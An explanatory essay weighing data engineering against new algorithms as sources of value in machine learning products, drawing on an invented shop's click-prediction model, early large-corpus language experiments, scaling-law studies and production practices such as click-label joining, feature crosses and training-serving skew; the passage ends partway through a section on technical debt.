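# Data engineering and algorithmic novelty as sources of value in deployed machine learning

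## What is being claimed, and what are the parts of a machine learning product?

Machine learning software learns its behaviour from recorded examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Companies use it to rank search results, choose advertisements, recommend films, flag fraudulent payments and generate text. All of these products need data and an algorithm that learns from it, and the people who build them disagree about which deserves more of their time. Many practitioners think most of the value comes from data engineering, which means collecting, joining, cleaning, labelling, selecting and serving the data that a model learns from and runs on. They think little comes from algorithmic novelty, meaning a new model architecture, training objective or optimisation method. Zinkevich gives the best-known version of this view in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's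 engineering practice: "most of the gains come from great features, not great machine learning algorithms."

That sentence combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false. A small, invented product will make them easier to separate.

### From a logged click to a ranked page

An online shop sells kitchenware. When a customer opens the saucepan page, the shop has to put 300 items in order. Its owners want the items this customer is most likely to click to come first.

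Each time the shop displays an item, its server writes a line to a log recording the customer, the item, the time, the position on the page, and whether the customer clicked. The click is the label, which a model will learn to predict. The rest of the line contains little that helps a model predict clicks, so another program joins it to the shop's other tables and computes features. A feature is one input to the model, such as the item's price, the share of visitors who clicked on it last week, or whether this customer has bought the same brand before. The pipeline is the software that carries this data from the server's log to the training file and, later, to the live page.

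The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. Suppose the shop uses logistic regression, a simple and very old method. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score *z*, and converts the score into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A saucepan with a score of −2 has about a 12% predicted chance of being clicked, and one with a score of −3 has about a 5% chance. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the recorded clicks as closely as possible. When the next customer arrives, the pipeline recomputes the same features for all 300 saucepans, the model scores them, and the page lists them from most to least likely to be clicked.

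*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of production systems, distinguishes between data-driven changes, such as adding a feature, and model-driven changes, such as moving from a tree-based model to a neural network. When an engineer proposes either kind, it goes through the same checks. The engineer first computes an offline metric, a score on stored examples that the model did not see in training. A common metric is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

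The offline metric is meaningful only when compared with that of a baseline, the established method that the new one has to beat. Here the baseline is the logistic regression already running, but before the shop had any model, it would have been a list of best-sellers. If the offline metric improves, the shop runs an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some customers get the old ranking and others the new one, and compares clicks or sales. The two measurements can disagree, and only the A/B test records what customers do when the page they see changes.

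### What "data" and "algorithm" can mean

Telling the shop to improve its data could mean at least four different projects. The team could train on two years of clicks instead of three months, which gives the model more examples. It could delete clicks from price-comparison robots, which gives the model cleaner examples. It could start recording each item's delivery time, which adds a new kind of information, or feature. Or it could repair the plumbing, such as the nightly job that copies prices to the live page. If that job broke in March, the model has since been learning from correct prices but ranking items with stale ones. Engineers call this kind of mismatch between training data and live data "training-serving skew". Repairing the job restores the prices the model should have had all along, without adding examples or new kinds of information.

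Adding rows and adding features have different limits. The weights of a logistic regression with twenty features may have settled after three months of clicks, in which case another 21 months of rows with the same features will barely change them. A new feature can let the model distinguish two saucepans that had identical values for every existing feature, which no number of extra rows could do.

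Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2022) make a similar division in *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish extending a dataset with new instances, features or labels from refining the existing data, and they stress that the aim is more appropriate data, not simply more data. Their scheme mostly leaves plumbing to the neighbouring discipline of machine learning operations. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google suggest that a mature system might end up as at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. This is a rough estimate of code volume, and glue code can be indispensable without improving the system's rankings.

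Feature design is hard to classify as either data work or model work. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) counts it as part of data pre-processing, whereas *Operationalizing Machine Learning* lists it with experiments on models. The practitioners' claim treats it as data work, and much of the claim's plausibility depends on that choice. The division also changes with the model used. Some models learn their own internal description of the raw input, called a learned representation, so an improvement that once took a hand-made feature comes from the architecture instead.

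"Algorithm" also needs care, because a shop can change its algorithm without inventing one. Suppose it replaces logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, an established method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The code is free in standard libraries. Adopting established methods is ordinary practice. In the survey by Kalinowski and colleagues, about 60% of practitioners reported using neural networks, 56% decision trees and 45% ensembles that combine several models, all of them long-established families. If sales jump after the switch, that is evidence against the view that the choice of model hardly matters, but not against the view that a shop has no need to invent algorithms. Somebody did have to invent boosted trees, so whether novelty pays depends on whose accounts one looks at and over how many years.

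### Effort, performance and money

The most modest version of the claim is that most of the work in machine learning goes into data. The usual figure is 80%. Lawrence (2019), in *Data Science and Digital Systems*, repeats it as an anecdote, with 80% of resources going to data and perhaps 20% to the model, and complains that companies prefer to hire people who work on models. The survey evidence for the figure is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data*, a 2020 blog post, looked for surveys supporting it and found one that came close, a 2016 poll by the data-labelling company CrowdFlower. That poll reached 79% only by adding 19% for collecting data to 60% for cleaning and organising it. A 2018 survey by Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, gave about 11% for gathering data and 15% for cleaning it.

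Later estimates also vary. Participants in *Whither AutoML* (2021) spent roughly half their time on data pre-processing, but a high share is expected because they used tools that automate the choice and training of models. In early 2022, Kalinowski and colleagues asked 188 practitioners in 25 countries to divide their effort among seven phases of a project. Pre-processing took 18.2% and data collection 16.1%, together about a third. Model creation took 15.9%, slightly less than the 16.9% spent on understanding the problem. The respondents were a convenience sample, and their answers predate the boom in products built on large language models. Still, this is the most careful of these surveys, and it supports a weaker version of the effort claim, that data took about twice as much work as models but well under four-fifths of the total.

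A separate claim, about performance, is that the next improvement to a product is more likely to come from work on data than from work on algorithms. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research lab and later led Baidu's AI team, has argued along these lines. MIT Sloan reported that he favored spending more time on data because algorithms had already come so far. His argument therefore depends on the state of the art at the time, and it would no longer hold if a much better algorithm appeared. Jakubik and colleagues distinguish model-centric development, which holds the dataset fixed and varies the model, as academic benchmarks and competitions do, from data-centric development, which holds the model fixed and varies the data. They regard the two as complementary and expect a finished system to need both.

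The commercial claim is that profit goes to whoever holds the data. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) reasoned that leading teams publish their methods and can mostly replicate one another's software within a year or two, but that it is very hard to get access to someone else's data. Ng concluded that data was "the defensible barrier for many businesses", and also named talent as a scarce resource. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Machine Learning Race Is Really a Data Race* made the same case to managers, but added that companies will learn nothing new from data their competitors also hold. Investors took up the idea as the "data moat", a data advantage that keeps rivals out of a market. In a later letter, *How to Build AI Startups Part 2*, Ng called the topic controversial and recalled investors who had asked every AI startup about its moat, as if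 all of them should be building one.

The money claim does not follow from the performance claim. If the shop's best new feature comes from a file that a supplier sells to every kitchenware shop in the country, the shop gets more clicks, but its competitors can buy the same file the following week.

### Average and marginal gains

Nor does the performance claim follow from the one about effort. Suppose the shop's first logistic regression earned 5.5 clicks per 100 page views, and that after 1,000 days of engineers' work the figure stands at 10.0. The team now has to decide how to spend the next 50 days. Its records, with gains in clicks per 100 page views, look like this:

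| | Days so far | Gain so far | Average gain per 50 days | Expected gain from the next 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on data | 800 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Work on models | 200 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.4 |

Data work has taken 80% of this shop's effort, so the effort claim holds in its most famous form. Data work has also produced twice as much improvement per day, on average, as model work. But the next 50 days would produce four times as much improvement if spent on the model instead of the data, so the performance claim is currently false for this shop.

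The expected gain from the next 50 days is the marginal gain, meaning what one more unit of effort adds given everything already in place. It falls below the average gain over time because teams tend to do the most rewarding work early. The first features the shop added gave the model new information, while the thirtieth mostly repeats what the other 29 already convey. Much data work also only keeps the product from getting worse. An engineer who spends a month repairing feeds prevents a loss, which may be well worth a month's salary even though clicks don't rise.

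One such shop does not refute the performance claim, which is about what is likely across many products, but it helps show what counts as evidence for it. The relevant evidence compares what the next piece of data work and the next piece of model work would each add to the same product, preferably at equal cost. Time sheets do not provide this comparison. Neither does the fact that a model is useless without data, since data without a model could not rank the shop's products either.

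### Why the credit has no unique division

Even the "gain so far" column hides an assumption, namely that each improvement belongs either to data or to models. Suppose the shop carries out both of the projects it was weighing. The data project records which type of hob each customer owns and which hobs each pan suits. The model project replaces logistic regression with boosted trees. The team tests every combination:

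| Clicks per 100 page views | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| **New data** | 10.1 | 11.1 |

The new data barely improves the old model. Logistic regression gives each feature one fixed weight, so it can learn only that pans which suit most hobs are slightly more popular with everybody. The trees can combine the two facts and show induction pans to people with induction hobs. Data and model are complements here, meaning that each is worth more when the other is present. The new data adds 0.1 without the new model and 0.7 with it.

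Together the projects gained 1.1 clicks. The order in which the shop installed them doesn't change the final product, but it does change how much of the gain the shop attributes to data. If it installed the data first, it will record a gain of 0.1 from data and 1.0 from the model. If it installed the model first, it will record 0.4 from the model and 0.7 from data.

Engineers often try to settle such questions by ablation, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes as removing a component, retraining, and checking how much worse the result is. In this shop, removing the new data reduces the gain by 0.7 and removing the new model reduces it by 1.0. Those losses add up to 1.7, which is more than the total gain. Adding each project alone to the old system produces gains of 0.1 and 0.4, which add up to only 0.5, less than the total. Sculley and colleagues call the general problem "Changing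 Anything Changes Everything". A new feature can alter the weights of all the existing ones, as can changes to training settings or data selection, so nobody can isolate a single improvement cleanly.

The standard remedy in game theory is the Shapley value, which, as the textbook chapter *Cooperative Games* explains, averages each contributor's marginal contribution over every order of joining. Here it gives data (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.4 and the model (1.0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, which sum to 1.1. But weighting the two orders equally is a convention. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), which covers the related problem of dividing credit among a model's features, describes families of allocation rules that include the Shapley value. It also questions whether the axioms usually offered in defence of the Shapley value are a robust justification. For the shop, such rules could give data any share from 0.1 to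 0.7, or 9% to 64% of the gain.

The table does show what to do next from a given cell. Starting from the old system, the model is the better project. Once the trees are running, the data project that looked weak from the old system is worth 0.7. A company that publishes only a "before" and an "after" has filled in two of the four cells, so its readers cannot work out either figure. Some experiments do fill in the whole grid. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* crossed language-model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years.

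The shop's engineers could also have kept logistic regression and written the combination by hand, as a single feature that records whether the pan suits the customer's hob. Suppose this feature raises the old model's figure on the new data from 10.1 to 11.0 and leaves the other cells of the table unchanged. Boosted trees would then add only 0.1 with the new data, compared with 0.4 without it. Data and model would become substitutes because of a feature that one team would log as data engineering and another as modelling.

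## Where did the claim come from, and what did the first experiments show?

The idea that data matters more than algorithms spread from research on language. Around 2000, researchers in that field usually compared learning methods on collections of about a million words, although the web already held hundreds of billions. A 2001 experiment and essays from 2009 and 2012 supplied arguments that practitioners still repeat, usually without the original qualifications.

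### A billion words for a grammar checker

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) began as an attempt to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft Research. Banko and Brill asked how best to spend a fixed amount of time on the checker. They could have modified standard algorithms, explored new ones or designed more sophisticated features. Before trying any of these, they checked what would happen if they trained an existing method on much more text.

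Their test task was to choose between words that writers often confuse, such as *then* and *than*, or *weather* and *whether*. The program receives a sentence with the word blanked out and has to pick the right one. Well-edited text already contains the right answer, so every occurrence of these words is a labelled example that nobody has to label by hand.

They compared four established learners. Winnow and the perceptron give each feature a weight and adjust the weights after mistakes, while naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. All three used nearby words and short patterns of words and parts of speech as features. The fourth, a memory-based learner, used only the words immediately before and after the gap and chose the candidate that had appeared most often between those two words.

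Banko and Brill assembled a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They trained the learners on larger and larger portions of it and tested them on a separate million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Average accuracy over ten sets of confusable words was still rising at a billion words, and each tenfold increase in text added about the same number of percentage points. For *then* and *than*, accuracy rose from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion, which removed about two-thirds of the errors. For *among* and *between*, it rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

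The ranking of the methods changed as the training data grew. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill ran five learners without tuning them. The worst learner with about 20 million words beat the best one with a million. The memory-based learner, the crudest method, was among the best at a million words. It kept improving with more data but was the worst at a billion. The choice of algorithm therefore still mattered when data was plentiful, but the experiment undermined the habit of choosing algorithms by their results on small collections. Banko and Brill urged researchers to build larger annotated collections and to put less emphasis on comparing methods trained on small ones.

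The labels also had to be right for more text to help. In another test, Banko and Brill started with a million correctly labelled words, trained ten naive Bayes classifiers on resampled versions of them, and used the classifiers to label the rest of the corpus. They added an example to the training data when all ten agreed on its label. Accuracy on *then* and *than* rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words labelled this way, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million. When they accepted every automatic label, accuracy fell to 76.0%.

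A year later, Curran and Osborne's *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* challenged the advice to concentrate on size. They measured how quickly each word's share of the total settled in 1.145 billion words of newspaper and newswire text. The shares of very common words such as *the* and *in* were close to their final values after 5 million words. The share of *tightness* had still not settled near the end, although the word occurred 2,652 times, because it came in bursts. They concluded that very large corpora call for more work on statistical models, not less. Their evidence is indirect, since they measured word frequencies instead of accuracy at a task. They also left the articles in their original order, whereas Banko and Brill had mixed their sources. But a running product also receives its data in order, including any bursts.

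### Counting phrases at Google

In 2009 three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, drew a general recommendation from results like these in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. Machine learning had done best at speech recognition and translation, even though they are harder than sorting documents by topic. The researchers' explanation was that people already transcribe speech and translate text every day. The European Union translates documents and broadcasters caption programmes, which produces huge collections of inputs matched with the desired outputs. Hardly anyone routinely marks up the grammar of sentences, so a program that parses sentences has to learn from examples annotated by experts, who are slow and expensive and often disagree. Their first lesson was to use data already available at scale instead of hoping for annotated data that isn't available. They also recommended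 methods that can learn from unlabelled data, because there is so much more of it.

Their second lesson was that memorising works well when there is enough to memorise. Speech recognisers and translation systems both relied on a language model, which estimates how likely each word is to come next. The usual kind counted n-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive words. A five-word model looks at the previous four words and computes

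probability of the next word = (count of all five words together) / (count of the first four).

If a corpus contains "was born and raised" 10,000 times, and "in" follows 8,000 times, the model gives "in" a probability of 0.8.

The formula fails for sequences missing from the corpus because it gives them a probability of zero. Researchers had developed elaborate smoothing methods to estimate those probabilities from the sequences that did occur. A larger corpus contains more of the sequences the model will have to process, so fewer probabilities need to be estimated this way. It also records individual idioms and exceptions, many of which a general rule would get wrong. Halevy and colleagues pointed out that much web data consists of events that are individually rare but collectively frequent, so discarding the rare ones is almost always a bad idea. Counting is also practical, because the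 time it takes grows only in proportion to the amount of text and many computers can share the work.

Google had already released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web pages in 2006, and Halevy and colleagues thought the size of the data outweighed its spelling mistakes and broken sentences. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained language models on up to two trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They introduced Stupid Backoff, a very simple smoothing method. When a sequence doesn't appear in the training data, the method uses a shorter one and applies a fixed penalty.

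The essay's best-known conclusion is that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" trained on less data. This comparison changes both the model and the amount of data, and the essay gives no figures comparing simple and elaborate models trained on the same text.

### What replaced the word counts

*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) made such a contest possible by providing a fixed training text of about 0.8 billion words. The paper scored models by perplexity, where lower is better. A model that gives the *N* words of a test text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ has a perplexity of e raised to the power −(1/*N*)(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ). For example, a model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/50 would score 50.

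Several of their models included a recurrent neural network, which processes a text one word at a time and maintains a learned representation of the text so far. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues then trained much stronger recurrent networks on the same benchmark.

| Model | Year of result | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Five-word counts with Stupid Backoff | 2013 | 87.9 |
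| Five-word counts with Kneser-Ney, a more elaborate smoothing method | 2013 | 67.6 |
| Recurrent network combined with word-sequence features | 2013 | 51.3 |
| Best single recurrent network | 2016 | 30.0 |

When models were trained on the same text, elaborate smoothing beat simple smoothing, and the best neural networks beat both. The best network's advantage was especially large on rare words, where memorising was supposed to work well. Training the best networks also took far more computation, three weeks on 32 graphics processors compared with three hours on 100 ordinary processors for the Kneser-Ney model. But an earlier recurrent neural network listed by Jozefowicz and colleagues scored 68.3, slightly worse than the count-based Kneser-Ney model.

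Much of the improvement came from using longer passages. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) reports results on the same benchmark for networks restricted to short sequences. With five words, the network scored 70, against 68 for counts. Its score improved to 54 with nine words and 49 with thirteen. Tables of counts are of little use at thirteen words because few sequences of that length repeat exactly.

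Counting has since become useful again, with far more text. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed five trillion tokens so that a program could find the longest passage matching the current one, whatever its length. In a test with 360 billion tokens, five-word counts predicted 29% of the next tokens in human-written documents, and the longest-match method predicted 47%. Both methods used the same text, so the gain came from a better algorithm. Liu and colleagues also used the counts to supplement the neural networks that had displaced them. Adding counts to models with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) reduced perplexity by up to 73%.

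The 2009 argument's preference for abundant, unannotated text survived. Neural language models also learn by predicting the next word, so any document supplies its own labels. Neural networks later replaced the count-based models the argument favored, even in translation. Neural language models depend on abstract representations without counterparts in language, though Halevy and colleagues had warned that these are hard to learn and tend to lose information.

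### Domingos on features and clever algorithms

The importance of feature design, another part of the modern claim, gets little attention in Banko and Brill or the Google essay but is prominent in a 2012 article by Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington. *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* collects twelve lessons that practitioners knew but textbooks left out. On why some projects succeed and others fail, Domingos wrote: "Easily the most important factor is the features used." A model often cannot learn much from raw data, but people who know the subject can turn that data into features that make the problem easy. This work is harder than choosing a learner because it must be redone for each domain, whereas one learner can serve many.

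Another lesson, headed "More data beats a cleverer algorithm", is for a team that has already built the best features it can and still needs more accuracy. Domingos thought the quickest solution was often to get more data. His rule of thumb was that a dumb algorithm with a great deal of data beats a clever one with a modest amount. As in the Google essay, the two sides of the comparison have different amounts of data. Domingos argued that cleverness adds little because most learners do roughly the same thing. They put a new example in the same class as the examples near it, and differ mainly in what counts as near.

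Domingos gave nearly as much space to qualifying the rule as to stating it. Data alone is never enough, because a learner needs assumptions to predict anything about cases it has not seen. With 100 yes-or-no features there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible examples, and a million labelled ones leave nearly all the rest undetermined. Some models also stop improving with more data. In a simulation that Domingos described, naive Bayes was more accurate than a more flexible rule learner with up to 1,000 examples, but its accuracy levelled off at around 70%. Simple methods were common partly because complex ones took too long to train, a limit that faster computers could relax. Domingos expected that clever algorithms that make the most of the available data and computing power would often prove worthwhile in the end, and cited the Netflix Prize, a film-recommendation contest whose winner combined more than 100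 learners.

These are an experienced researcher's judgements, and the article contains no measurements of how much features, data and algorithms each contributed to real projects. Domingos also saw no sharp boundary between designing features and designing learners, so the article does not easily support crediting one at the expense of the other.

### From more text to better products

Banko and Brill started with a question about marginal gains but measured only the gain from more text. They tested only established learning algorithms, not new ones. Neither paper reports a trial of the grammar checker with users.

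Banko and Brill also tested only one kind of data work, adding examples, and kept the same kinds of features throughout. When they examined a sample of the errors winnow still made after training on a billion words, 57% involved an informative word that was missing from the training text, which more text might fix. In another 42%, the features did not contain enough information to settle the answer, so a team would have needed better features or a different model.

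Free labels made the experiment unusual as well. Banko and Brill estimated that checking part-of-speech tags by hand for a billion words would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour, though they hoped better tools would cut this steeply. Whether a company should buy more data at such prices depends on how fast errors fall. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied this at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and thought that Banko and Brill's curves looked like a power law:

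error = *a* × *m*^*b*

Here *m* is the number of training examples, *a* depends on the problem and the model, and *b* is a negative number that determines how steeply errors fall. In their own tests on translation, language modelling, images and speech, *b* usually lay between −0.07 and −0.35. Better models reduced *a* but did not seem to change *b*.

The exact shape of the curve relating performance to the amount of data is uncertain. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) found that performance on vision tasks rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, up to 300 million images. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, treats a power law as a good candidate that researchers had not yet tested properly against alternatives.

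If the power law holds, it gives the amount of extra data that would reduce error as much as a better algorithm. For translation, Hestness and colleagues measured *b* at about −0.128, so halving the error would take roughly 225 times as much data. A new model that made 10% fewer errors at every dataset size would help as much as 2.3 times the data. Banko and Brill could get a thousand times more labelled text for almost nothing, so adding data was the obvious choice for them. A company that pays for each label might find the new model cheaper.

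## How does work on data raise a product's performance?

Banko and Brill got their labels free because well-edited text already contained the right words. Companies that rank advertisements or search results get labels almost as easily, from their users' clicks. But a click reaches the company's servers separately from the record of the page that prompted it, sometimes minutes later, so engineers have to build software that matches the two. Much of the data work that improves a product is unglamorous engineering like this.

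### Turning clicks into labels

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2014) describes a Facebook program called the "online joiner". Each time a user's action loaded new content, Facebook's servers gave the request an ID number. They recorded the features of every ad on the page under that number, and any click on an ad carried the same number. The joiner held each displayed ad in a queue while it waited for a matching click. It labelled the ad as clicked if one arrived before the waiting time ran out, and as "no click" otherwise. It then passed the labelled example to the program that trained the model.

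The joiner has to wait because not clicking produces no signal. Suppose the kitchenware shop also buys advertising, and 10,000 displays of an ad eventually produce 100 clicks, with 60 arriving within a minute, 90 within ten minutes and 99 within an hour. A joiner that waits one minute will record 40 of the 100 clicks as "no click", and the model will learn a click rate of 0.6% instead of 1%. Waiting an hour removes nearly all of this error, but the shop then needs enough memory to hold an hour of displays, and its model always trains on data at least an hour old. Facebook cared about the delay because fresher training data made its predictions more accurate.

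Facebook's engineers found that a queue of manageable size kept the error to a fraction of a percent, and they could measure and correct the rest. The shop could make a similar correction by dividing its learned rate by 0.6, the share of clicks that arrive in time. That would fix the average but not the differences between products. If customers hesitate longer over a $200 pan than over a $20 one, the corrected model will still underestimate the rate for the expensive pan.

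A fault in the joiner can also do a lot of damage quickly. If a bug cut off the supply of clicks, the joiner would label every ad as unclicked, the model would soon predict no clicks, and Facebook might show fewer ads. The paper suggests disconnecting the training program automatically when its incoming data changes abruptly.

### Turning records into features

A simple model often cannot use a raw record well. If price enters a logistic regression as a single number, every extra dollar moves the score by the same amount in the same direction, so the model cannot learn that customers prefer mid-priced pans. One remedy Zinkevich describes is to sort prices into bins, such as "under $30", "$30 to $80" and "over $80", and replace the price with a yes-or-no feature for each bin. The model then learns a separate weight for each feature. The exact boundaries matter little, and bins that each hold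 an equal share of the examples capture most of the benefit.

A cross combines two features into one. Suppose the shop's customers click on pans at these rates, and that the shop has displayed all four combinations equally often:

| | Steel pan | Aluminium pan |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer with an induction hob** | 12% | 5% |
| **Customer with a gas hob** | 5% | 12% |

Owners of induction hobs and owners of gas hobs both click on about 8% of the pans they see, and steel and aluminium pans both get clicks on about 8% of displays. A logistic regression with one weight for the hob and another for the material therefore predicts about 8% for every combination. Crossing hob with material creates four yes-or-no features, one per combination, and exactly one is "yes" for any display. The model can now give "induction and steel" and "gas and aluminium" a score of −2 and the other two a score of −3,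 which reproduces the click rates in the table.

Crossing features quickly multiplies their number. Crossing ten types of hob with 300 pans makes 3,000 features, and crossing those with 50 regions makes 150,000, many of which will hardly ever occur in the log. Zinkevich's rule of thumb is that the number of weights a linear model can learn is roughly proportional to the number of examples. For a search engine with 1,000 labelled examples, Zinkevich recommends about a dozen carefully designed features, such as the number of words that the query and the document share. Ten million examples might support 100,000 features, each recording whether a particular word occurs in both, and a billion might support ten million. All three work out at roughly one feature per hundred examples. If the rule is even approximately right, more rows and more features each make the other more useful. Another 21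 months of clicks may not improve a model with twenty features, but may still make thousands of new features usable.

Historical counts summarise past behaviour, such as the share of a pan's displays that led to a click last week. Facebook's engineers found such features more informative than facts about the moment, such as the time of day. Small counts can mislead, because a new pan with one click from two displays has a click rate of 50%. A common fix is to add imaginary displays with a typical click rate, say 100 displays with five clicks. The new pan then scores 6/102, or about 6%, while an established pan with 80 clicks from 1,000 displays scores 85/1,100, or about 8%. Counts from elsewhere in the company also help with new items. Zinkevich suggests that YouTube could choose the next video to recommend partly from the sequences of videos people watched after arriving through its search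 page.

Zinkevich recommends choosing new features by looking for patterns in the examples that the model got wrong. If the model seems to rank long posts too low, the team should add post length as a feature. This works only when the mistakes are also errors under the model's objective. Engineers at an app store may dislike seeing a joke app among the results for "free games". But if people who search for free games install it, a new feature that identifies joke apps will not lead a model trained to predict installs to demote it.

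### Logging features when the page is served

Many of these features change by the hour. A post might have three comments when a user sees it and 40 by the time the nightly training job looks up the number. The model then learns how often people click on posts with 40 comments, although this user saw one with three. This mismatch is called training-serving skew, and it can occur even when no job has failed and both numbers were correct when the software read them. Click counts cause a worse problem, because a count looked up too late can include the click that the model is supposed to predict. The model will then score very well offline without improving the live product.

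Zinkevich's solution is to save the features when the live system uses them and train on those saved values. Zinkevich reports that switching to this method simplified the code for YouTube's home page and brought "significant quality improvements", but gives no figure for the improvements. A team that cannot log everything can log a small fraction and use it to check the rest. Zinkevich also recommends sharing code between training and serving, and sending the same example through both. The two scores should be identical, and any difference probably means an engineer made a mistake.

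Logging has a drawback for teams that add features often. A log contains only the features that existed when the page was served, so a feature invented in October has no saved values for September. The team can wait for new data to accumulate, or reconstruct the old values from other tables and risk the skew that logging was meant to prevent.

### Failures that raise no alarm

A machine learning product usually keeps running but gets slightly worse when an input disappears, whereas ordinary software often crashes. Zinkevich explains that a model adjusts when one of its tables goes stale, so the product still behaves reasonably well and declines gradually. Google Play, Google's app store, once had a table that nobody had refreshed for six months, and refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%.

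Zinkevich does not say how Google measured the 2%, and the gain only recovered a loss. It was still large by the guide's standards. Elsewhere, Zinkevich treats several quarters without a launch that improves a key metric by more than 1% as a sign that a product has plateaued.

More recent evidence suggests that such faults remain common. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce, and asked each group to walk through real incidents. Corrupted, missing or stale data was the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. One team had written a filter that excluded a quarter of its data, and didn't notice for a few months. Another saw the volume of its model's predictions drop and traced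 the problem to a feature that had started arriving empty.

To catch these faults, the groups tracked simple statistics such as the share of missing values in each feature and the share of positive predictions. If a model that normally flags 5% of cases suddenly flags 20%, either the population has changed or something has broken. But tracking everything produces false alarms, so one team reacted only when several signals moved together. Many groups still relied on people to notice odd results, and one participant said that colleagues were their monitoring tool.

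*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of incidents in AI systems more generally, classed 19 of 36 publicly verifiable cases (53%) as silent. None of the silent cases were infrastructure failures, which tend to set off standard error alerts. The sample consists of incidents with documented harm, and most everyday faults never become public, so the 53% cannot be used to estimate how many everyday faults are silent.

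### Correcting for position and feedback

Users click more on whatever is at the top of the page. A model that doesn't account for this will score the top item too highly and keep it at the top, where it gets still more clicks that reinforce the score. Zinkevich recommends including an item's position as a feature during training, then giving all candidates the same default position when the live system scores them.

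Suppose shoppers click on pan A in 12% of its displays in first place, and on pan B in 5% of its displays in fifth place. Their scores are −2 and −3. From other pans that have appeared in both places, the model has learned that first place adds 1.5 to the score compared with fifth. In fifth place, pan A would therefore score −3.5, a click rate of about 3%, so pan B should rank higher. The subtraction works because the model adds the effect of position to the effect of everything else, which is why Zinkevich warns against crossing position with features of the item. The shop must also have varied which pans it put first, because otherwise the model could not separate the effect of position from the effect of the pan itself.

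This problem is harder for filters, because they hide rejected items from users. When a spam filter blocks a legitimate message, the system collects no evidence that the recipient wanted it. Zinkevich suggests exempting 1% of traffic from the filter and training on what users do with those messages. A filter that blocked 75% of spam would still block at least 74%, and its training data would no longer depend on its own past decisions. One of the teams that Leest and colleagues interviewed does something similar, making predictions for a portion of its traffic without acting on them. Other teams said that regulation or the consequences of mistakes ruled this out.

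Sculley and colleagues point out that feedback can also pass between separate systems. One model might choose the products on a page while another chooses the reviews beside them. When the first improves, people click differently on the reviews, and the second model's training data changes although nobody has changed that model. Loops like this are hard to detect, especially when they act slowly.

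### Simple things first

Zinkevich recommends starting without machine learning if a simple rule will do, such as ranking apps by number of installs. If machine learning would double a product's performance, Zinkevich estimates that such a rule will achieve half of that gain. The team then builds a working end-to-end pipeline with a simple model and a few features. The first model brings the largest improvement, so it doesn't need to be sophisticated, and its simplicity makes faults in the pipeline easier to find. The team next adds as many sensible features as it can and combines them in intuitive ways before it turns to complex models.

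One argument for this order is that it makes improvements easier to measure. Training a deep neural network twice on the same data can produce two different models, which makes it hard to tell whether a new feature helped or the second run was lucky. A logistic regression avoids this problem, and it outputs probabilities that engineers can check against observed click rates. This order makes sense even for a team that expects to use a neural network eventually.

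Zinkevich says this advice holds "for a long period of time", until no simple tricks are left, and then "cutting-edge machine learning might indeed be in your future". By then, monthly gains are shrinking and experiments begin to improve some metrics at the expense of others. Zinkevich recommends deep learning at that point, along with new kinds of information, such as everything a user has read in the past year. Sometimes the objective that the model optimises is causing the plateau, and the team has to change it. Zinkevich admits that the guidance for this stage is more speculative and that teams have to find their own way.

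So the best-known statement of the practitioners' claim applies mainly to young products. It is also based on one engineer's experience at Google, and includes examples but no count of how many launches of each kind succeeded.

### What each new input costs

Every feature also has to be maintained. Sculley and colleagues borrow the term "technical debt" from software engineering, where it means the extra work later that results from shortcuts that let a team move quickly now. They argue that machine learning systems accumulate this debt in ways that are easy to miss, because much of it lies in the data rather than the code. Standard tools can list all the code a program depends on, but comparable tools for data were far less common in 2015, when the paper appeared.

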